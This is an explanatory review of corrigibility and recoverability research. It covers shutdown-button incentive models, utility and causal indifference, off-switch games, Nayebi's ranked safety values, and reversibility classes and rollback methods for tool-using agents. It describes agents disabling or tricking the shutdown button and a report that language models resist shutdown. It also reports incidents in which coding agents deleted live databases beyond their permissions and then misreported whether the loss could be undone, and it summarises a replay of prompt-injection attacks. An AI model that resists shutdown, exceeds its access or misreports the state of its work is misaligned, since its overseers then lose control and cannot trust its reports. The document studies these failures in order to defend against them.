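The obvious remedy is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues tested this idea in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose the programmers are equally likely to press the button or not. The agent expects 10 points from its task if they don't press it, and gets $c$ points for shutting down if they do. It could also disable the button or trick the programmers into pressing it, and either action would lower its score by one point.

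| First action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $5+c/2$ |
| Disable the button | $9$ |
| Trick the programmers into pressing it | $c-1$ |

The agent disables the button if the shutdown reward $c$ is below 8 and tricks the programmers into pressing it if $c$ is above 12. Tricking them is dangerous because the agent might do something harmful on purpose to get them to press the button. If tampering lowers the agent's score by only 0.1 points, the safe range for $c$ shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. The right value also changes as the agent works. If good luck raises the expected task score to 100, a reward of 10 for shutting down is far too low.

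*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent with access to its own shutdown button would press it. This gets the agent to the recovery state, but the agent decides when.

Another idea is to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain by influencing the programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways the penalty doesn't cover. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a paper by Schlatter and colleagues which reports that unfinished tasks already lead some advanced language models to resist shutdown.

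### An agent with nothing to gain from the button

A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutdown automatically. If $U_N$ is the score for the task and $U_S$ is the score for shutting down properly, the agent maximises

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S+f & \text{if somebody does.}\end{cases}$$

The compensation $f$ depends on the agent's first action and makes the expected score the same whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues proved that, until the agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will.

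Such an agent doesn't resist its off switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either, so it doesn't keep the recovery state reachable. Suppose it is about to write the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't do so if this takes even a second longer. If a press would then fail to stop the machines, $U_S$ falls, but $f$ rises to compensate.

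The method can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the task is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which is worth 10 points. The compensation for a press equals the score the agent expects when the button isn't pressed, so the agent now expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

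*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examines a later method, causal indifference, which scores each policy in two imagined worlds and adds the scores. In one world the request to shut down comes whatever the agent does, and in the other it never comes. The agent can't gain by influencing the request, but it loses points if it would be unable to obey one. So it has a reason to write software that can stop the machines, but it still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to request a shutdown.

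### A working button that nobody presses

In a simple model, an agent runs a machine in a factory. Each day, the machine has a 10 percent chance of having a fault that only the agent can detect. A day's work is worth 1 point to the operator if the machine is sound and −5 if it is faulty, because a faulty machine damages everything it touches. A day with the machine off is worth 0. Every morning the agent reports how many parts it made the day before, and the operator can press an off button that always works.

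The report is true, but it doesn't mention faults. The operator knows this, so she works out the average value of letting the machine run:

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4 .$$

This is better than 0, so she never presses the button. Shutdown is reachable every day, and even guaranteed, since she has a policy that would certainly stop the machine. Yet the machine never stops, even when it is faulty. She would like to press the button only on bad days, but all days look the same to her. If the reports mentioned faults, she would stop the machine on one day in ten and average 0.9 points.

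"People can turn it off" therefore combines four demands, and an agent can fail any one of them while meeting the other three.

| Demand | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The switch exists where people can get to it | The robot has locked it in the kitchen |
| The switch works | It stops the agent but not the other agents it has started |
| People know when to use it | The reports leave out faults |
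| The agent complies | A chatbot receives the request and opens a new chat window |

Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience covers every demand except the third. It requires the agent and any agents it has created to shut down with certainty if someone asks. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so it can represent both an agent that tries to obey but can't and a plug that people can pull regardless of what the agent decides.

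For the third demand, they define vigilance. A person is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever what she knows gives her reason to expect a better result from shutdown than from letting the agent continue. The factory operator is vigilant in leaving the machine on, since continuing is worth an average of 0.4 points given what she knows. If a faulty day instead lost 20 points, the average would fall to −1.1, and a vigilant operator would keep the machine off every day. Vigilance keeps her from losing points on average, but without better reports she can only leave the machine always on or always off.

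Soares and colleagues asked for an agent with no incentive to cause the operator to press the shutdown button, but reporting a fault can lead the operator to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops their condition because an agent may be right to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This seems sensible, as long as the agent reports real faults and doesn't create them.

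Missing information can make bypassing the off switch the best choice even for a well-meaning agent. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an assistant is uncertain about what a person wants but shares her payoff, so it always lets her decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) changes the game so that each player knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code that would delete the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

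| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore includes bypassing the switch. If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could decide correctly every time and the average would be 2, so in this case it would have no reason to bypass her.

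Garber and colleagues found that smaller improvements can backfire. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes it best for the assistant to ask less often. These results also depend on the person and the assistant sharing the same payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an agent to pursue a person's interests is a difficult open problem.

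### Five values in order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores and ranks them. In the simplest version, the agent has one action to propose and one round in which to wait for approval, act without it, or switch itself off.

| Rank | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
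| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the estimated chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 if not |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of extra measures, as in attainable utility preservation |
| 5 | Task | The usual reward, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that the less important values can't outweigh the more important ones. If $B$ is 1 and the smallest impact penalty is also 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then gives at least $7-4-3-1=-1$, and acting without approval gives at most $-7+4+1=-2$, whatever the other scores are.

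Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch as it was, makes only true statements, minimizes its impact and then does the task as well as it can. This policy takes up people's time, because the agent does nothing until someone gives approval.

Switch access is second in the order, but this proof doesn't use its weight. The model assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so the switch is safe once the agent waits. The proof therefore doesn't cover an approved action that damages the switch in a way the person didn't foresee. The score also penalises any change, so repairing a broken switch loses as many points as breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues, however, wanted agents to make such repairs.

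The factory agent's reports pass the truthfulness test, but so would silence, and Nayebi accepts that true messages can leave out crucial facts. Among true, low-impact messages, the agent picks the one with the best expected task score. If that score matches what the operator cares about, the agent reports the fault. If the score is only a count of parts, the agent has a reason to keep quiet. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people on average assumes that the person is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm.

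A real system would have to learn these scores from data. With the weights above, if the total error in learning and planning were 0.01, the chance of failure would be at most about 2.3 percent. But the learned total must be nearly right in every possible situation, and a system that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in a rare one.

For longer tasks, Nayebi adds rules that the agent must not weaken human control gradually, and that any agent it starts must have the same values. The guarantees for these tasks are much weaker. Each later round counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the safety margins must outweigh everything that could follow. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist if $\gamma$ is below a third, and suggests limiting the rewards otherwise. However, the first three weights must each be larger than the fourth, which adds to the future rewards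 that the fourth must outweigh. This means $\gamma$ must be below 0.1, so the agent would value a reward two rounds away at less than a hundredth of the same reward now. The bound on benefit to people is useless in practice, because it requires even the worst safe situation to give the maximum task score, and then allows no error.

### What a test can certify

Someone might tamper with an agent and replace its values, so Nayebi asks whether an inspector could tell if a given agent will ever break the rules. No method can do this for every agent. One could build an agent that runs some computer program and disables its off switch if the program ever finishes. An inspector who could always predict what such agents will do could also predict whether any given program will finish, and a method that does this for every program has been proven impossible. An inspector may still be able to prove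 that a particular agent will or won't break the rules, and the backward search still gives the answer for a machine with a finite number of states.

Nayebi proposes instead to check a limited number of steps by running the agent many times. The stated aim is to certify that the chance of a violation during those steps is zero, but the test passes any agent whose estimated rate is below a quarter. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass. A stricter inspector could require 300 runs without a violation, which would show with about 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

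*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that if nobody can ensure from inside the agent that it will stop, regulators should rely on permissions that limit what it can do and on outside controls that work without its cooperation.

### Is off a safe state?

Turning off a coffee machine is harmless, but turning off the system that is flying an aircraft, with nobody at the controls, could kill everyone on board. No sensible person would press that off switch, even if it worked and the agent cooperated fully.

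Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, caution, which requires that shutting the agent down do no harm on average. They wanted to rule out an agent that obeys every shutdown request but makes itself so indispensable that a vigilant person would never make one. The autopilot is just as hard to turn off between take-off and landing, although it did nothing deliberate to bring this about. Carey and Everitt give the similar example of a system in charge of an electricity network, and say that ideally the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

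For the aircraft, the recovery state could be "a pilot has the controls and the autopilot is off". On request, the autopilot would stop following its route, hold the aircraft steady until the pilot confirms that she has taken over, and then switch off. If nobody confirms, it would have to land before switching off. This works like the backup controllers for vehicles, and it limits what the autopilot may do beforehand. If a pilot needs 20 seconds to take over, the autopilot must avoid any situation in which it couldn't keep the aircraft safe for that long. It also needs enough fuel to reach a runway in case nobody takes over.

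A handover means that the agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Soares and colleagues describe this difficulty using the example of a building site. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but if the agent had to take down everything it had started to build, parts of the agent might stay active for hours or days. They also warn that an agent could follow clean-up instructions in a way that nobody intended. A designer should therefore specify what the agent may do during a handover and how long it may take, and check that people can still shut it down by force if it overruns.

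### An agent that guards its switch

The robot in the kitchen may have locked the door because someone told it to keep its off switch usable. A child might break the switch or a visitor might spill water on it, so the switch is safest if nobody can get near it. A technician who comes to replace it would also look like a threat. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that stops agents from resisting changes to their goals, and found that these agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the button among the things an AI should do. Soares and colleagues warn against preserving shutdown "at all costs", because the agent might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

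One reply is that a switch behind a locked door isn't usable, so the robot has failed at its goal. This is right if the goal is about what people can do rather than the condition of the switch. Such a goal rules out locking everyone out, but the robot could still admit only the owner. Holtman's definition refers to "authorized parties", so someone has to decide who they are and the robot has to recognise them. If the list is too short, a babysitter can't turn the robot off in an emergency.

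A better reply is to limit the agent's own actions instead of giving it an outcome to protect. Nayebi's rule for longer tasks uses a measure $L$ of how much control people have lost, from 0 to 1, and requires that

$$E[L_{\text{next}}\mid\text{the agent's action}]\;\le\;E[L_{\text{next}}\mid\text{doing nothing}] .$$

This rule doesn't require the robot to lock the door when a child is about to break the switch, because a robot that does nothing obeys it. Locking the family out breaks the rule because it reduces their control. The rule would still permit some forms of guarding, but the deference value requires the robot to ask first.

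The drawback is that a robot with this rule has no duty to repair a switch that someone else has broken. Soares and colleagues' milder alternative, telling people about the damage, would mostly solve this problem, because the family could then decide who should fix the switch.

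## A software agent that changes live systems

A software agent can seem to return to an earlier state instantly, whereas a robot has to travel back to its charger. The agent uses a language model, which does a task by calling tools, such as commands that edit files, send emails or change databases. The model works from its context, a running text of its instructions, earlier reasoning and the result of each tool call. If the agent goes wrong at step 12, its operator can cut the text back to step 11 and let the agent continue.

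Cutting back the agent's text does not undo its actions elsewhere. If the agent emailed a customer at step 12, it loses its record of the email, but the customer still has it. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) therefore divide an agent's state into two parts. The context state is what the agent has read and worked out, and they argue that an operator can always cut it back. The world state is what the agent has changed elsewhere, and how much of it anyone can restore depends on what the agent did.

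Restoring only the context can do harm, because an agent that has lost its record of the email may send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a tool called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent may retry after it is restored from an earlier point.

The context is also harder to cut back if the agent keeps notes between sessions. If the agent picks up a false claim on Monday and copies it into a summary, deleting Monday's text leaves the claim in the summary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts stored information as recoverable only if people can also roll back what the agent derived from it and the decisions it affected.

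### Classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world state.

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, don't change the world. (The name is a little misleading, since it usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. The agent can create a file and then delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. For example, the agent can cancel a ticket for a fee.
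- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Examples are settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and attach a rule to each about when the agent may act alone.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a saved earlier state | Recording a change in the version-control program Git | Act, then tell someone |
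| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

They set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A file that only an administrator can restore doesn't meet the second condition.

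The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The right classification depends on what the email says, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a salary list.

### When the user has second thoughts

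Zhai and colleagues wanted agents to cope with users who change their request while the agent is working. They measure the loss from such a change by adding together what it takes to compensate for actions that no longer fit and the work that is discarded. If the agent has only read files, almost nothing is lost. If it has booked the wrong hotel, someone has to pay the cancellation fee, even if the agent is very capable. If it has done something irreversible that conflicts with the new request, it can't fully satisfy that request.

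This has been summarised as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", which follows directly from the definitions of the classes. Once the agent has acted, better planning can't make the action easier to undo, but better tools can, for instance by offering a cancel command. Designers can also arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

The paper also makes a weaker claim. It defines a task's reversibility ratio as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and concludes that if the ratio is 0.75, at least a quarter of the agent's steps will have unavoidable costs. That would be true if the agent used all its tools equally often. But an agent with three harmless tools and one that sends payments, which also has a ratio of 0.75, may take a hundred steps without paying anyone.

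Their method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and returns to the point just before it. In one run, an agent was planning an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight earlier steps, compensated for one and replanned the rest. The researchers compared this method with four others, running each method 144 times on simulated tools. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

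| Response to the change | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens (units of text processed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Note it and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting over and discarded far fewer steps, though it used more tokens. Every change to the user's request contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. Since going back discarded less than one step on average, the changes must usually have come right after that action. The agent would discard more steps if a user changed her mind an hour later.

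### A snapshot, a migration and a tidy-up

A single job can include actions of several classes. Suppose an online shop takes 20 orders an hour, day and night. It has two snapshots (complete saved copies) of its database, from 2 a.m. on Monday and 2 a.m. on Tuesday. On Tuesday at 10 a.m., an agent takes a new snapshot. It then migrates the database to a new format that stores the street and city of each address in separate fields. Finally, it deletes the two older snapshots to save space. The agent's account can create and delete snapshots, but only the shop's administrator can restore one.

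| State of the database | After the snapshot | After the migration | After the deletion | Orders lost if she restores it at 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | Restorable | Restorable | Gone | 700 |
| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | Restorable | Restorable | Gone | 220 |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Restorable | Restorable | Restorable | 60 |

Taking the snapshot is harmless and adds a state to return to. After the migration, the old format exists only in snapshots, so the agent depends on the administrator to restore it. The agent could instead write a script to rejoin the address fields, but only if the migration kept all the information. The deletion is the only step that removes a way to return to an earlier state, even though it changes nothing the shop uses.

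Suppose someone notices at 1 p.m. that the migration has dropped the flat numbers from all the addresses. The 10 a.m. snapshot still has them, so deleting the older snapshots did no harm. If the administrator restores the whole snapshot, the shop loses the 60 orders that have come in since. She would do better to copy the missing flat numbers into the live database and leave the new orders alone. Any flat numbers missing from those 60 orders aren't in the snapshot, so she would have to ask those customers for them.

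Suppose the migration went well, but a faulty script had overwritten the prices of old orders on Monday afternoon. Both of Tuesday's snapshots contain the wrong prices, and the agent has deleted Monday's snapshot, the only one with the right prices. Nobody at the shop can restore the prices, although the company that hosts the database might be able to if it keeps deleted snapshots for a while.

The agent met its return requirement if the recovery state is the database as it was just before the migration, because the administrator can restore that at every point. If the recovery state can be any state from the past two days, the agent broke the requirement by deleting the old snapshots. Waiting a week before deleting them would have used only some extra storage.

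The table also shows that restoring a snapshot can remain possible while its consequences get worse. With each hour that passes, restoring any of the snapshots loses another 20 orders.

### Undoing someone else's work

Zhai and colleagues define a reversible action as one whose inverse exactly cancels it. The inverse does this if it comes immediately after the action. But if an agent creates a file and a colleague then writes a page in it, deleting the file also deletes the page.

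Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo methods in situations like this. In one experiment, an agent saved a copy of a text file before editing it, and someone else sometimes edited the file afterwards. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
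|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased that person's work | Left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased that person's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

All four versions produced the same results. Leaving the file alone protects the other person's work but doesn't fix the agent's mistake, so someone still has to reconcile the two edits.

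In a test with the database program SQLite, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state, but the other person's row was lost. A check that only compares the database with the recovery state would have counted this as a perfect recovery. The robots in earlier sections mostly worked alone, so nobody else's work depended on the state they were leaving.

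Git's undo command worked after an ordinary commit, which is a recorded set of changes, but there were two exceptions. If the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a contributor had committed after the agent, undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this second problem.

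Whether a draft survived closing a browser tab depended on the page and the browser, so no single label for "close tab" is right in every case. When the researchers reopened the tab, an unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three, while one that the page had saved locally after every keystroke came back in all of them.

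Waghmare and Sufi designed these small tests to check particular claims. None of the tests had two people editing at the same time, so real recoveries could fail in other ways.

### Transactions, sagas and an undo stack

Programmers can also back out of a job with a transaction, an older method than snapshots. A transaction is a group of database changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. The program can cancel the whole group until it commits the transaction, but not afterward, and a transaction can't cover actions outside the database, such as sending an email. The commit may also come sooner than the agent expects. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each update before replying, so when they then sent the command to roll back, there was nothing left to cancel.

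Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for jobs too long for one transaction. A saga divides the job into steps, each with its own compensating action. For example, an agent might book a flight, then a hotel, and then find that no rental car is available. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight, paying any fees.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. SagaLLM also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which others, and under what conditions. If the flight falls through, the graph could show that the airport transfer must be cancelled too but that a restaurant booking at home can stay.

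*SagaLLM* also stores the details that compensating actions will need, because language models tend to lose them over a long job. For the same reason, an operator can't always cut back an agent's context safely. If the text she removes contains the only copy of the hotel's booking number, the agent may no longer be able to cancel the room.

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud systems. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, with the latest on top. STRATUS commits or reverses each transaction based on a number that measures how serious the fault is. The aim is for no transaction to leave the cloud system worse than before, which the designers call transactional non-regression.

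Suppose three services are failing, and the agent moves some traffic to another server and then shortens a time limit. If five services are now failing, the undo agent restores the time limit and then moves the traffic back. If only one is failing, STRATUS keeps the changes.

This gives the agent a way to undo every transaction, but it protects only what the number measures. Deleting the shop's old snapshots wouldn't cause any service to fail, so a rule that counted failing services would commit the deletion, and nobody would notice the loss until they needed Monday's prices. The undo agent also needs a working inverse for every action on the stack.

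Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, instead place a nonblocking supervisor, like the factory controller's, between the language model and its tools, so that the agent always has a way to finish its run.

Few research systems seem to have a way to roll back. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They say their collection is not a complete census of the field, and it covers published research, so commercial products may offer more. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud computing research, recommends that designers enforce safety properties that allow rollback of an agent's actions, citing STRATUS as its example.

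### What recovery needs besides a saved state

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that a saved state isn't always fit to resume from. In their example, an agent is editing a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version, and the newer checkpoint B contains an experimental edit that failed a required check. A tool call then fails and the agent has to recover. Starting again would repeat the approved work, and restoring B would bring back the rejected edit. The agent should restore A, as long as the approval still holds.

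In their notation, if $B_t$ is the set of saved states at time $t$, the agent should look for

$$\ell_t=\text{the newest } b\in B_t \text{ that current evidence and rules support},$$

which may be older than the newest saved state, or may not exist. Support can expire. Suppose a manager allows an agent to send out a price list until 10 a.m., and the agent crashes at 9:30. If it restarts at 11 from a checkpoint saved at 9:15, its context still shows the permission, but the permission has lapsed. An exact copy of the old state is misleading here because the world has moved on.

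Even if Checkpoint A is good, the next action needs its own permission. If the failed tool call might already have changed something, retrying it could make the change twice. Zhang and Liu therefore want the system to either approve a saved state and an action together or stop and ask for help.

They tested parts of this on file-editing tasks and showed that an agent could restore a forbidden checkpoint exactly, repair it and finish with a valid document. Checking the accuracy of the restoration or the final result would not reveal that the checkpoint was forbidden. They also want tests to include both cases where the agent must continue and cases where it must stop, since a system that always stops would look perfect if tested only on the latter. They supplied the checks and rules for their experiments, whereas a real system would have to find out which approvals still hold.

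*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about tool calls with unknown results. Suppose an agent asks an accounting service to create an invoice and gets no reply. The service may never have received the request, may have created the invoice, or may still be working on it. A minute later, the agent asks whether the invoice exists, and the answer is no. If the agent sends the request again, the first request may still go through, leaving the customer with two invoices.

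What the agent can safely do depends on the service.

- If the service recognises repeated requests by a key, the agent can send the same request again with the same key, provided the key hasn't expired.
- If the service guarantees that it finishes every request within five minutes, the agent can wait until 12:05 and ask again. A reliable "no" then means that it can retry.
- If the service offers neither, the agent may have to leave the question open and hand it to a person.

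The agent can't make up for a missing guarantee by improving its own records. It could plan to delete any duplicate invoice, but the delete request might also time out, and deleting an invoice doesn't recall a copy the customer has already received.

Zhu and colleagues built a controller that tracks every state the service might be in, given the replies so far. It blocks any action that would cause a new violation in even one of those states, however unlikely. Like a guaranteed return, this rule does not rely on luck. A planner works within those limits to choose whether to wait, ask, retry or compensate.

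In one test, two language models worked under the same blocking rule, with and without the planner's recommendations for the next step. With the recommendations, they finished 30 of 58 tasks with evidence that the result was complete and would stay so, compared with 9 without them. In a separate test without language models, three simpler sets of rules did as well as the planner, each completing 28 of 37 cases. These results suggest that clear advice may matter more than elaborate planning, though the researchers didn't give the models advice from the simpler rules. The controller received a full list of the ways each service might behave, which few real services could provide.

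### Asking before acting

An agent that checks whether it can undo an action before taking it will sometimes have to stop and ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi built a program that looks up each tool call in a registry and asks a person to approve anything in classes R2 to R4. The registry covers 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to software. It labels 333 of them as having no effect. Of the other 203, it labels 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

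The labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, and he rated 30 of them as harder to undo than that label indicates. Sufi was the only reviewer and is also an author, so his review isn't independent evidence, but the disagreement shows how much the ratings depend on what counts as undoing.

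They then applied the program to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, attackers had hidden instructions in text that the agent read. The researchers could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and they compared three rules for deciding when to ask.

| When the program asks | Attack actions it would have stopped to check | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
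|---|---|---|
| Before highly damaging actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| By class, with extra care once the agent has read data | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule's advantage over the second depends on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. All three rules trigger frequent approval requests. The last rule would have interrupted about 85 percent of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, leaving only 119 to finish without a request. The replay can't show whether people would have read the requests carefully or just clicked "approve".

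POLAR, the system of Kang and colleagues, checks each proposed call without asking anyone. It searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the call and scores the sequence by its weakest step. An exact inverse can score up to 1, an irreversible step scores 0, and a compensable step loses points for what it can't recover. The version they tested blocked any call that scored below 0.8. If cancelling a booking loses 30 percent of its value, the cancellation scores at most 0.7, so the agent can't make the booking.

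The effect of blocking calls depended on the agent. On airline tasks, blocking raised the average score of a small model, Llama-3.1-8b, from 0.29 to 0.47. For the strongest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, it lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Across six models and three types of task, the score improved in 8 of 18 combinations. A weak agent may gain because many of its blocked calls were mistakes, while a strong agent loses calls it needed. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much damage the blocking prevented.

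### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent deleted a live company database with thousands of entries despite a code freeze. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He added that Replit was wrong and the rollback had worked.

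He could have learned this from Replit's documentation, which The Stack found described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also reverted database changes. That rollback also discards the user's later edits and the agent's conversation, so it would have had the same drawback as restoring the shop's snapshot. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive announced better rollback, automatic separation of test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

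The second case had worse backups. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions. The volume held the live database and its backups, so a single command deleted both, and the newest remaining copy was months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

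Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent as writing that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test system. The agent also called deleting a database volume the "most destructive, irreversible action possible". Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from the past few months. But a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the story had "a happy ending" thanks to Railway, which suggests that the hosting company was able to restore the missing data.

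In both cases, the agent's statements about whether the damage could be undone were unreliable. The Replit agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, and the PocketOS agent called its action irreversible when the hosting company could apparently help. A user who believes such a statement may stop looking for a way to recover, or may keep working and add to what a rollback would erase. It's safer to check the backups directly, and to test before the agent starts whether someone can restore them.

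A backup may also save only part of the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only some of the contents. At PocketOS, a recent copy under a separate account would have survived, because the agent's token couldn't have deleted it.
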